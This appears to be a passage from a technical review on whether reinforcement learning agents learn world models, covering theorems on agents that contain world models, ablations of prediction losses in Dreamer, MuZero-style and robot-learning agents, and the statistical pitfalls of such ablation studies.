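If the values and rewards are known, the only unknowns are the transition probabilities, and each goal gives one linear equation in them. Suppose there are three possible next states, with $M_g$ equal to 0, 1 and 2, and the action value is 1. The action could always lead to the middle state, or to each of the other two half the time. A second goal that rewards only the middle state would distinguish these two cases.

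Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite environment with random transitions, having as many goals as states is enough for almost any choice of rewards. If the transitions are deterministic, one goal is enough for almost any reward function. The exceptions include some very common rewards, such as a reward given only for reaching the exit of a maze. A state at distance $d$ from the exit then has value $\gamma^d$, so two states at the same distance have the same value and can't be distinguished by it.

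They also tested agents that had no dynamics loss and no dynamics module. One controlled a two-jointed arm and learned to move its fingertip to four target positions. To extract a world model, they searched for the dynamics that best fitted the agent's action values and the known rewards. The action values were quite inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal in the real environment. This was true even when the new goal was to reach a certain joint velocity, although the agent's original goals all concerned position.

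In a second environment, a car on a hill, one agent trained on four target positions and another on four target velocities. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The shared extraction procedure may explain some of this agreement, but the result suggests that quite different objectives can lead to nearly the same world model. Deleting one of several such objectives may then remove very little of that model. The extraction shows that the information can be decoded from the agent's values, but not whether the agent uses it.

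### A theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *General agents contain world models*, using only the agent's behaviour and not its values. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. They also assume that the agent observes the state fully and can get from any state to any other. The agent takes a goal as input and chooses its actions deterministically. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

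The agent also has to be competent. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is called the failure rate. Under these assumptions, the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

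With a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 100, the bound is about 0.075 for a transition with probability 0.5 and about 0.015 for one with probability 0.01. The second bound is larger than the probability itself, so an agent can meet the conditions without having learned that a rare transition exists.

In the proof, an experimenter estimates the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$ by giving the agent a goal with two alternatives. The agent must try the action $n$ times, returning to $s$ each time, and get the outcome $s'$ either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. Its first action commits it to one alternative. The number of times $s'$ occurs follows a binomial distribution, so an optimal agent switches from "more than $r$" to "at most $r$" when $r$ reaches the median.

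Suppose the true probability is 0.3 and $n$ is 10. The chance of at most two successes is 0.38, so at $r = 2$ the agent chooses "more than two". The chance of at most three is 0.65, so at $r = 3$ it chooses "at most three". Because it switches at $r = 3$, we can infer that the probability is near 3/10. An agent with a positive failure rate may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

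Short-horizon goals don't have this requirement. If the goal is to reach a certain state on the next step, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to get there, but not the probability that it will. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such goals gives no information about the size of the transition probabilities. If an agent's remaining losses depend only on immediate outcomes, training on them may never restore a deleted ability to predict.

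The competence condition is demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if a deterministic agent is not optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, then for any failure rate below 1, it will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They replace the global condition with a local one, which concerns only goals that isolate a single transition. For a transition with probability 0.5, a failure rate of 0.05 and depth 20, their bound on the error is 0.04, compared with 0.17 from the original theorem. The guarantee covers only the transitions on which the agent has shown that it performs well, so its world model may be accurate for some transitions and wrong for others.

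Real agents may do better than the worst case. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely on some goals and so violated the competence condition. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which the agents did well on average.

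*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and cannot see the full state. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that is allowed to fail half the time can choose between the two alternatives at random and reveal nothing. The extension to hidden states depends on the experimenter phrasing the goals in terms of the true states, even if the agent cannot observe them. If the goals concern only observations and all states look the same, an optimal agent does not need to learn the dynamics.

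These theorems treat the policy as a whole, meaning everything that turns an observation and a goal into an action, so none of them locates the world model in a particular component. Richens and colleagues note that their result proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. If an experimenter deleted the dynamics loss from a goal-directed agent with a planner, and the retrained agent still achieved long sequences of goals, its policy would have to contain the transition probabilities. They could be in the dynamics module, the value head or the policy head, or spread across all three. The five-component agent does not meet the premise, since it pursues a single reward function and takes no goals as input.

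### Prediction without a prediction loss

Experimenters can also make a task require prediction by withholding observations. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) let an agent see its environment at each step only with probability $p$. The rest of the time, the agent's policy receives the output of an internal network, which takes the previous observation and action as input. The policy's input does not indicate which of the two it is. Training adjusts the policy and the internal network together to maximise reward, and no loss compares the network's output with the real next observation.

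In one of Freeman and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and keep it there. Agents that saw only 10 percent of the frames still solved it, and at 5 percent they succeeded about half the time. To find out what the internal networks had learned, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside them, then ran those policies in the real environment. Policies trained inside networks from agents that saw few frames could often swing the pole up, though most could balance it only briefly. When observations were plentiful, the agent did not learn a model because it did not need one.

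To the researchers' surprise, a network trained to predict the next observation was a worse environment for training agents than the best network of the same size trained without a prediction loss. Making the predictive network ten times wider removed the disadvantage. The prediction loss was therefore unnecessary for learning a usable model here, and a small network trained with it may have used capacity on details the task did not require.

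The models were accurate only where the task needed them to be. In a grid world with apples to collect and fires to avoid, a typical convolutional model predicted the next view well for moves down and to the right, but not for moves up or to the left. Those two directions were enough for the agent to manage the task. A fully connected network, with almost nine times as many parameters, learned outputs that had no recognisable relation to the next view. Agents using it scored only somewhat lower, apparently because the policy could use these outputs as features even though they weren't predictions. Training on a task can therefore lead an agent to fill a gap in its information without determining how.

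Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, studied a different capability, keeping track of one's own attention. Their agent follows a falling ball across a noisy grid and catches it with a paddle. The agent has to keep a small, noise-free attention window on the ball, and it has to work out the window's position from the picture. It can also see and move a black square on a second grid. In an earlier version of the task, the designers hard-wired this square to copy the window's position. In this version, the reward does not depend on the square.

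| Condition, with half the pixels noisy | Tracking reward (maximum 4) | Catching reward (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent learns to move the square | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Square hard-wired to the window | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Learned agent, square moved at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Learned agent, square removed | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Agent trained without the square | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The agent that had to discover a use for the square did as well as the hard-wired one. A separate network could identify the window's position, out of 64 possibilities, with 61 percent accuracy from the square alone, so the agent had not learned to copy the position exactly. Accuracy was 40 percent even when the square moved randomly, partly because the square and the window start in the same place and move down together. Accuracy was 60 percent from the picture alone and 81 percent from the picture and square together,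 so the square contained information about the window's position that the picture lacked.

The agent could learn to track its attention without hard-wiring, but it still needed a component for storing the information. Without the square, it failed to learn tracking, at least within a similar amount of training. How much the agent needed tracking also depended on the noise. When every pixel outside the window was black, the window was easy to see, and moving the square at random hardly affected performance. Even then, the square's learned movements revealed more about the window's position than random ones did. This suggests that training can produce a capability the agent barely needs, though the study trained only one agent at each noise level.

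### When the task demands too little

Some tasks that seem to require prediction can be done without it. Freeman and colleagues give the example of balancing a pole that is already upright. Near that position the dynamics are linear, with one matrix of coefficients. A controller designed for a different, randomly chosen matrix will often stabilise the real pole too, so the world model can be, in their words, "almost arbitrarily wrong". An agent trained on this task could therefore keep its full score after a loss ablation that removed its ability to predict. Swinging the pole up is harder, and their agents relied most on their learned models during this part of the task.

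Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, put a number on how strongly a task demands a distinction. Their agent acts in several environments with different dynamics and has to work out from experience which one it is in. Suppose that two environments require different actions in the same state. Let $\rho$ be the minimum probability that a near-optimal agent reaches that state, $T$ the latest step at which it does so, and $\Delta$ the value lost by choosing the wrong action there. The agent's memory must distinguish the two environments if its total value is within

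$$\tfrac12\, \rho\, \gamma^{T} \Delta$$

of the optimum in both.

With $\rho = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $T = 100$ and $\Delta = 10$, the threshold is about 0.9, so an agent that falls 2 points short of the optimum may never have learned to distinguish the two environments. The threshold shrinks if the decisive state is rare, comes late or makes little difference to the outcome, so an agent can then score well without the capability. If the same action is good enough in both environments, the theorem does not require the memory to distinguish them. Even when the memory distinguishes the environments, it need not contain their full dynamics. To recover the dynamics, Yamin and colleagues require the memory to predict the values of additional goals that test individual next-step outcomes.

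All these guarantees concern agents that already perform well, which takes training. Letcher and colleagues varied the size of the network controlling the two-jointed arm and found that agents with higher scores contained more accurate world models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between score and model error. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) changes one detail of a state in the game Crafter and measures how a model-free agent's predicted value responds. It reports that the value function forms an implicit world model after many training steps. Sensitivity to such changes is weaker evidence of a world model than accurate prediction of the next state, but the timing matters for ablations. If an experimenter stops training early, the agent without a prediction loss may not yet have learned to predict, though it might have with a longer run.

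## What happened when world-model losses were removed from agents?

The training signals that still reached the world model after each ablation explain most of the apparent disagreement among published ablations of world-model agents. One agent lost almost all its skill when researchers stopped a single prediction loss from training its world model, yet agents of similar design do well without that loss.

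### Blocking gradients in Dreamer

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, the second version of the Dreamer agent, which learned to play Atari games at a human level by practising inside its own world model. At each step, a recurrent network updates a memory $h_t$ from the previous state and action, and an encoder computes a latent state $z_t$ from $h_t$ and the current image. A dynamics predictor learns to predict $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, so that the agent can later simulate sequences for which it has no images. Three heads take $h_t$ and $z_t$ as input: one reconstructs the image, one predicts the reward, and one predicts whether the episode continues.

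The encoder and the dynamics predictor each output a probability distribution over latent states, $q$ and $p$. A further loss uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to bring them together:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = 0.8\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p\right] + 0.2\,\mathrm{KL}\left[q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)\right],$$

where sg is a stop-gradient. The first term trains the dynamics predictor to match the encoder. The second, weaker term makes the encoder's states easier to predict. As in the original Dreamer, the policy and value losses never train the world model.

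To find out what the image loss contributes, Hafner and colleagues put a stop-gradient between the image head and the model state. The head kept learning to reconstruct images from the state, but its errors no longer shaped the state. The agent did worse on 51 of 55 games, better on three and about the same on one. Its clipped record mean fell from 0.25 to 0.01. This metric divides each score by the human world record, caps the result at 1 and averages over games. When they blocked the reward head's gradients in the same way, the clipped record mean was 0.24, and the agent did worse on 22 games, better on 15 and within five percent on 18. An average based on a professional gamer's scores fell from 11.33 to 6.18, but a few games dominate that average.

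The agent could still predict rewards after reward gradients stopped shaping the model state, because its reward head kept learning from states that the image loss had shaped. It needed those predictions, since its policy learned entirely from imagined rewards. The drop of 0.01 therefore measures only what reward gradients add to the model state, not the value of predicting rewards.

The first half is harder to assess. The KL loss was still active, so the dynamics predictor was learning to predict the next latent state. But an encoder can also satisfy this loss by encoding every image the same way. Without the image gradients, only the reward and episode-end losses train the encoder to tell images apart, and rewards are rare in many Atari games. The ablated agent may therefore have predicted its latent states very well even though they contained too little information about the screen to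 be useful. The score cannot show whether the agent failed to represent the game in this way or failed to predict how it continues.

Hafner and colleagues report only game scores for this ablation, but the image head's errors could have helped to separate these explanations. The head kept learning behind the stop-gradient, so its error on current states would have shown how much information about the screen those states contained, and its error on imagined states would have shown how well the model predicted the screen.

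Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on the third version of Dreamer in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, using 14 tasks from several domains. In this version, value prediction also trains the model state, so they blocked reward and value gradients together in one experiment and reconstruction gradients in the other. Performance again depended mostly on reconstruction.

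The third version's two KL losses also have a floor of 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) and send no gradient when the divergence is below it. The designers added the floor so that training would not push the model towards states that are trivial to predict. If the states still lose their content after an ablation, the divergence can fall below the floor, and the dynamics predictor then stops learning too. Blocking one loss could therefore switch off another that the experimenter had left in place.

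### What can replace reconstruction?

Agents with other training signals do not depend on image gradients as Dreamer does. MuZero works with only reward, value and policy losses. Its policy targets come from a tree search, so they contain information about which actions turned out better several steps ahead. DreamerV2's world model receives no value or policy gradients, which is one reason why removing its image gradients does not make it equivalent to MuZero.

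*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) made Dreamer more like MuZero. It keeps Dreamer's recurrent world model and KL losses but replaces the reconstruction loss with two new ones. The first trains a value head to predict future reward from the model state. The second trains an action head to predict the action taken between the previous model state and the current image, using that state and the encoder's features for the image. The action head can do this only if the features reflect what the action changed, so its loss provides a training signal even when rewards are rare.

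MuDreamer averaged 784.7 points out of 1,000 on 20 image-based simulated robot tasks, compared with 739.6 for DreamerV3. Burchi and Timofte then removed the new heads, first separately and then together.

| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 784.7 | 849.6 |
| No value head | 628.8 | 745.6 |
| No action head | 648.0 | 810.8 |
| Neither head | 505.4 | 493.2 |

The last row allows a rough test for compensation. If the two losses have separate effects, removing both should lower the score by about as much as the two single removals combined. This holds for the mean, which fell by 155.9 and 136.7 points in the single removals (292.6 in total) and by 279.3 in the joint removal. The median fell by only 142.8 points in total across the single removals but by 356.4 in the joint removal, so on a typical task each head may have made up for much of the other's absence.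 With three training runs per task, this is only suggestive, but a researcher who had removed just the action head and looked at the median would have concluded that the head hardly mattered.

Burchi and Timofte also trained an image decoder behind a stop-gradient, only to inspect the model. Given five frames of context, the full agent's world model predicted the next 59 steps, and the decoded images stayed close to the real ones. Removing either head made the decoded images worse on most tasks. This is a rough manipulation check, which few of the other ablations have, but it relies on visual inspection and doesn't quantify the error.

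The decoder's images also showed that an agent can be trained with a loss and still lack the capability expected from it. When Burchi and Timofte replaced the plain backgrounds with videos of driving cars, DreamerV3 scored 83.6, not far above the 47.9 scored by random actions. Its reconstructions showed details of the background but left out the robot's body. MuDreamer scored 517.0, and its decoder showed the body against a blurred or single-coloured background. A reconstruction loss gives each part of an image weight in proportion to the number of pixels it covers, regardless of its importance. Hafner and colleagues suspected that this weakness explained DreamerV2's poor results on Video Pinball, where the ball occupies a single pixel.

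MuDreamer's substitutes do less well in Crafter, a simplified version of the game Minecraft. The Crafter score gives extra weight to rarely achieved goals. Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, measured a score of 7.3 percent for MuDreamer, compared with a published 14.5 percent for the third version of Dreamer. They think the likely cause is that actions give a comparatively weak signal in Crafter.

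Their own agent uses a different substitute. It turns each image into an embedding $u_t$, a list of numbers that does not depend on the agent's memory. A small network then predicts the next embedding from the updated memory $h_{t+1}$, with a stop-gradient on the target. This loss, which they call continuous deterministic representation prediction (CDP), brought the score to 16.2 percent, about level with Dreamer. The total reward was somewhat lower, at 9.8 compared with 11.7.

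Three ablations each removed a different part of Dreamer-CDP's training signal. Without the CDP loss, the agent is equivalent to Dreamer without reconstruction, and it scored 3.2 percent. It scored 12.7 percent with the CDP loss but no gradients from the reward head, and 6.3 percent without the two KL losses.

The last of these is close to the kind of removal people usually assume an ablation performs. In Dreamer, the heads read either the memory or the encoder's latent state, never the dynamics predictor's output. So the only published loss that trains the dynamics predictor is the KL loss, which compares its output with the encoder's state. Without that loss, the predictor should stay at its random starting values, and the agent has to use it untrained when it imagines. Even so, the agent kept some ability to predict, because the CDP loss still trained the memory to contain a forecast of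 the next embedding, and the agent uses that memory when it imagines. This may be why it scored about twice as high as the agent without the CDP loss, which kept a trained dynamics predictor but had little useful information to predict.

### Removing the latent-prediction loss from agents like MuZero

The ablation closest to setting $w_{\text{dyn}}$ to zero in the five-component agent comes from EfficientZero. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, built EfficientZero by adding three features to MuZero so that it could learn from two hours of play. One is a dynamics loss, which they call a consistency loss. They argued that MuZero's losses provide too little information when data are scarce. A reward is a single number and often zero, and value targets are noisy, whereas a latent state provides hundreds of numbers to match at every step.

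On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, the full agent averaged 1.943 over 26 games, with a median of 1.090. Without the consistency loss, the mean fell to 0.881 and the median to 0.340, a larger drop than removing either of the other two features caused. The reward, value and policy losses still trained the dynamics module. The effect varied greatly between games. Scores fell in 21 games, rose slightly in four and stayed the same in one. In Asterix, the score dropped from 25,558 to 2,066. In Breakout, the agent without this loss still scored 237 points, nearly eight times the human tester's 30.5.

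Ye and colleagues then froze the trained networks of both versions and trained a decoder to reconstruct images from the latent states. The decoder worked well for the current state with either version, but for states that the dynamics module had predicted one to five steps ahead, it produced recognisable images only with the version that had the consistency loss.

This result could mean that the ablated agent could no longer predict, or that its predicted states contained the right information in a form the decoder could not read. The decoder was built to read the encoder's states, and without the consistency loss, nothing requires the dynamics module to use the same format as the encoder. Ye and colleagues themselves describe the result as a shift between the encoder's states and the predicted states. Similarly, the output $p_1$ in the two-variable example contained the right information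 but was always exactly twice the quantity it should have predicted. A second decoder, fitted to the predicted states, would have tested whether they still contained the information. The agent's own reward, value and policy heads would not have had the same difficulty, since they had trained on predicted states.

*Simplified Temporal Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) removed a similar loss from a simpler agent, TCRL. TCRL's encoder and dynamics model are trained with only a consistency loss and a reward loss, both applied over several predicted steps. Without the consistency loss, the model learned from reward prediction alone. The agent still did reasonably well on simulated robot tasks of medium difficulty, but it failed on Dog Walk, which requires coordinating 38 control signals based on 223 measurements. The full agent scored more than 800 out of 1,000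 on that task. Replacing the consistency loss with reconstruction of the measurements also worked well enough on the medium tasks but not on Dog Walk. Testing only on the easier tasks would have suggested that the agent didn't need the consistency loss.

Zhao and colleagues also tried the reverse in a version of TCRL that learns from images. When they trained the reward function separately, so that its errors no longer reached the encoder and dynamics model, the encoder mapped all images to nearly the same latent state. A constant state satisfies TCRL's latent-prediction loss, so the agent had depended on the reward loss to prevent this collapse. Blocking reward gradients had almost no effect on DreamerV2, which must also reconstruct images and cannot do so from a constant state. The same change lowered Dreamer-CDP's score by only about a fifth.

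Dreamer-CDP also relies on latent prediction, but it trains its predictor and recurrent network with a learning rate about 67 times that of the encoder, which helps keep the predictions close to their moving target. Zhao and colleagues tried a ratio of five, and some runs still collapsed. Adding a loss that trains the agent to identify the action taken between two states, like the one in MuDreamer, prevented collapse. The measured importance of reward gradients therefore depends as much on the rest of the agent as on reward prediction.

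*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* describes the reverse of an ablation, adding a loss that MuZero normally lacks. The researchers trained MuZero to predict future observations, in addition to its usual targets, on two puzzle-like games and three simulated robot tasks. Final scores hardly changed, but rapid improvement began earlier on every task except one, in which a humanoid has to stand up.

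Scores did change markedly for one variant of MuZero, in which the tree search supplies training targets but does not choose the actions. This variant normally scored no better than an untrained agent on Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-link pendulum and rarely receives a reward, but it began to earn rewards when trained with the observation loss. The researchers concluded that without this loss, the variant's model was too poor to carry information about distant rewards back to earlier actions.

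A prediction loss more than doubled EfficientZero's score but barely changed the MuZero agents' score. The amount of training probably accounts for much of the difference. EfficientZero had two hours of play per game, whereas the MuZero agents had a large training budget, up to five million updates on the robot tasks. Ye and colleagues likewise found that with more data, the consistency loss mainly speeds up learning. This fits the expectation that an agent can eventually learn from reward and value losses much of what it learns early on from a prediction loss.

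### The ablations side by side

The table lists the main removals. "KL" stands for the losses that train Dreamer's dynamics predictor.

| Agent | Loss removed or gradient blocked | Main signals still reaching the world model | Change in score | Check on prediction in the ablated agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | Image gradients | Reward, episode end, KL | 0.25 to 0.01 (clipped record mean) | None reported |
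| DreamerV2 | Reward gradients | Images, episode end, KL | 0.25 to 0.24 | None reported |
| Dreamer, third version | Reconstruction gradients | Reward, value, KL | Larger drop of the two tests | None reported |
| Dreamer, third version | Reward and value gradients | Reconstruction, KL | Smaller drop of the two tests | None reported |
| MuDreamer | Value and action losses | Reward, episode end, KL | 784.7 to 505.4 (mean) | Decoded images, judged by eye |
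| Dreamer-CDP | CDP loss | Reward, KL | 16.2 to 3.2 percent | Example images from a decoder |
| Dreamer-CDP | Reward gradients | CDP, KL | 16.2 to 12.7 percent | None reported |
| Dreamer-CDP | KL losses | CDP, reward | 16.2 to 6.3 percent | None reported |
| EfficientZero | Consistency loss | Reward, value, policy | 1.943 to 0.881 (mean) | Decoded images of predicted states |
| TCRL | Consistency loss | Reward | Reasonable on medium tasks, failure on Dog Walk | None reported |

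The most severe drops occurred when the only signals left were rewards, which are rare in Atari and Crafter, and a KL loss that uninformative states can satisfy. EfficientZero, which still had its value and policy losses, kept more of its score. MuDreamer without its two extra heads had nearly the same remaining signals as DreamerV2 without image gradients, but it kept almost two thirds of its mean score. Many of MuDreamer's robot tasks give a reward at nearly every step, and it uses batch normalisation, a rescaling of activations that Burchi and Timofte found necessary to prevent collapse on some tasks. The agents, tasks and scoring rules differ too much for a precise comparison, so the table supports this pattern only as a hypothesis.

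As the last column shows, three of the ten ablations come with decoded images, and none with a prediction error for the ablated agent. The ablations are good evidence about which loss terms help these agents learn, but most of them leave open whether the agents with low scores had lost the ability to predict or had kept part of it.

### How much does MuZero's model predict?

Researchers have measured this more closely for MuZero itself. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, started from an idea called value equivalence. A model need not reproduce the environment's states, as long as it gives the right answers to questions about value. Formally, it is value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if, for every policy $\pi$ and function $v$ in those sets,

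$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model},\,\pi}\left[r + \gamma v(s')\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{environment},\,\pi}\left[r + \gamma v(s')\right].$$

A corresponding condition applies over several steps. The choice of policies matters a great deal. Suppose that in room A, moving left earns 1 point and moving right earns nothing, while in room B, moving left earns 1 point and moving right earns 5. A model that treats the two rooms as the same state is exactly right about an agent that always moves left, but it must be wrong about at least one room for an agent that moves right. If the training data come only from an agent that always moves left, no reward or value error will reveal the mistake.

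He and colleagues tested whether MuZero's model has this limitation in practice. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, and Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the real rewards $r$ with the rewards $\hat r$ that the learned model predicted:

$$\text{error} = \left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\right|.$$

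When the actions came from the agent's own current behaviour, the error was close to zero for short sequences but grew steadily with length, up to the five or ten steps over which the agent had trained its model. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the behaviour that produced its training data.

Next, to test the model on unfamiliar behaviour, He and colleagues ran every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two environments from each sampled state, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three environments, the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to become stronger with further training, perhaps because the agent's behaviour became less varied.

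They also used models saved at one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. This seriously limits planning, because an agent cannot find a better policy by searching a model that evaluates it inaccurately. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where the sequences may have been too short to show a difference.

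Planning experiments confirmed that these errors matter. MuZero's tree search normally uses the policy head's suggestions to decide which actions to examine. To make the search depend on the model alone, He et al. gave all actions equal weight and replaced the value head's estimates with the results of random action sequences played out in the model. In Cart Pole the search still worked to some degree, though much less well than with the environment's true dynamics. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely.

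When the policy head's suggestions were restored, searching the learned model did better than the policy head alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. He and colleagues confirmed in Cart Pole that the suggestions kept the search closer to familiar actions, where the model's errors were smaller. So the policy head partly hides the model's weaknesses, and MuZero can score well with a model that would be of little use for planning from scratch.

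An agent trained without a dynamics loss can therefore keep part of the capability: it may predict the rewards of familiar actions a few steps ahead but misjudge actions it rarely takes. He and colleagues suggest that reconstruction or consistency losses might generalise better when data are scarce, because they give the model more to learn from at each step. EfficientZero's large drop in performance without its consistency loss fits that suggestion. A direct test would compare EfficientZero with and without this loss on action sequences that neither version would normally choose.

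## Can the score change for reasons other than the lost capability?

Suppose the five-component agent's score falls from 800 to 760 when its designers delete the dynamics loss, and they confirm that the retrained agent predicts badly. The 40-point drop still may not measure how much prediction contributes to the score. The designers chose the learning rate and the other loss weights for the full agent, and those settings may suit the retrained agent poorly. Deleting a loss also changes the size of the updates that the remaining losses make. Finally, two training runs may end up 40 points apart even if they differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the data.

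These effects can also hide a drop in score caused by the lost capability. An agent might lose 60 points because it can't predict and gain 60 because its encoder is trained on one fewer objective, so its score stays the same.

### A published drop that did not reappear

Action Chunking Transformers (ACT) is a widely used method for teaching robot arms from demonstrations. Its policy predicts the next 100 actions at once from camera images and joint positions. People perform the same task in different ways, so ACT includes an encoder meant to capture these differences. During training, the encoder compresses the demonstrated actions into a latent vector $z$ of 32 numbers, and the policy reconstructs the actions from $z$, the images and the joint positions. When the robot acts on its own, there is no demonstration to encode, so ACT drops the encoder and sets $z$ to zero.

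The original ACT paper removed the encoder and tested the result on two simulated tasks, handing over a cube and inserting a peg into a socket. With human demonstrations, mean success fell from 35.3 percent to 2 percent. The paper did not report how long the policies in this ablation trained, how many seeds it used or how uncertain the result was. ACT's first author later wrote that this part of the design "might not matter much".

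Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, repeated the ablation in the original code. After 10,000 training steps, with three seeds per version, mean success was 26.0 percent with the encoder and 45.2 percent without it. The comparison had reversed, mainly because of the cube task, where the two rates were 35.9 and 72.4 percent.

Those runs used camera images that had gone through lossy video compression. With the original images, the advantage of removing the encoder disappeared too. Over ten pairs of runs, the policy with the encoder did 3.3 percentage points better on average, with a 95 percent interval from −7.0 to +13.6. Under these settings, the interval rules out an effect as large as the published 33 points, but not a moderate benefit or harm. Success without the encoder did not fall to 2 percent in any of Kang's tests, and the cause of the published figure remains unknown.

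Training length alone could change which version scored higher. On the cube task with compressed images, both versions improved between 10,000 and 100,000 steps. The gap between their scores changed sign over that period and was always smaller than its standard deviation across seeds.

The choice of checkpoint, the saved copy of the policy that the researcher evaluates, had a similar effect. ACT's code picks the copy with the lowest loss on held-out demonstrations. With the encoder, that loss is

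$$L = L_1 + 10\,L_{\text{KL}},$$

where $L_1$ is the mean absolute error of the reconstructed actions and $L_{\text{KL}}$ is a KL divergence that limits how much information $z$ can carry. Without the encoder, the loss is $L_1$ alone. So the code selects the two versions by different criteria, and neither criterion measures success at the task. After 100,000 steps on the cube task, the version with the encoder was 4.4 points ahead at the final checkpoint but 4.1 points behind at the selected one. After 10,000 steps, using the selected checkpoint instead of the final one cost the version with the encoder 20 points and the other version only 2. In Kang's own implementation, selection instead widened the encoder's lead, from 6.2 to 10.4 points, so there is no standard correction to apply.

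### Did the encoder have anything to lose?

We can't tell from success rates whether $z$ carried any useful information in the first place. Kang tested this in trained policies by comparing the reconstruction error when using the encoder's $z$ with the error when $z$ was set to zero. At ACT's default settings, the error changed by less than 1 percent in six runs on the original images. The same test did detect a useful $z$ in a policy that Kang trained without the KL penalty, where using the encoder's $z$ reduced the error by 84 percent.

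Kang also replaced the encoder's output with random noise throughout training. On the cube task, success was 74.0 percent with noise, 74.4 percent with the real encoder and 74.2 percent with neither.

A rough calculation suggests why the default penalty discourages the encoder from passing on information. The reconstruction error in trained policies is about 0.09, while each nat of KL divergence adds 10 to the loss. Even a $z$ that made reconstruction perfect would lower the total loss only if its divergence were below 0.009 nats. But the penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because $z$ stayed nearly useless at a weight of 0.001, where each nat adds far less to the loss than perfect reconstruction would remove. Kang does not determine what else is responsible.

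On these tasks, the full agent had barely learned to represent differences between demonstrations, so removing the encoder could hardly take that capability away. Learning it would not necessarily have helped, either. Kang generated demonstrations in which a coin flip decided whether the robot handed the cube over high or low, and the result was available to the encoder before it was available to the policy. With a very small KL penalty, $z$ became useful for reconstruction, but the resulting policies succeeded less often than policies without an encoder. One likely reason is that they had learned to rely on information that is missing when the robot acts.

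### Seeds, episodes and weak tests

How precisely an ablation can measure an effect depends heavily on how many times the researcher trains each version. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between paired runs and $n$ is the number of pairs, the 95 percent interval extends

$$\frac{t\,s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

on either side of the average difference. The factor $t$, which comes from Student's t-distribution, is 4.30 for three pairs and 2.26 for ten. For ACT's cube task at 100,000 steps, $s$ was 8.3 points over three pairs, so the interval around the 4.4-point difference extends about 21 points each way. The interval from the ten pairs implies an $s$ of about 14 points. With that much variation, it would take about 35 pairs to measure the encoder's effect to within 5 points.

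Running more test episodes gives a more precise success rate for each trained policy, but it doesn't account for differences between policies from separate training runs. ACT's evaluation script also reuses the same 50 starting positions, so rerunning it doesn't test the policy from new ones.

Two training runs with the same seed may still produce different scores. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained add-on networks that supply a language model with a user's earlier news articles to help it classify a new one. Training the same version twice with the same seed gave accuracies of 74.5 and 73.5 percent, because the low-precision arithmetic was not deterministic. A one-point drop in a single-run ablation of this system would therefore be very little evidence of a lost capability.

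Too few test episodes can make every part of a system look unnecessary. In *SmolWAM*, Owolabi, Olawore and colleagues (2026) compressed a large robot model that predicts both actions and future camera views. They then created variants that each changed one thing in the training recipe, trained each for half the usual number of steps and tested it on 60 episodes. The reference version succeeded in 47, and every variant came within five of that.

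If two variants both had a true success rate of 78 percent and the episodes were independent, their success counts would differ by five or more in about a third of comparisons. The result therefore does not show that the changes were harmless. Owolabi and colleagues conclude that the test cannot distinguish between the variants.

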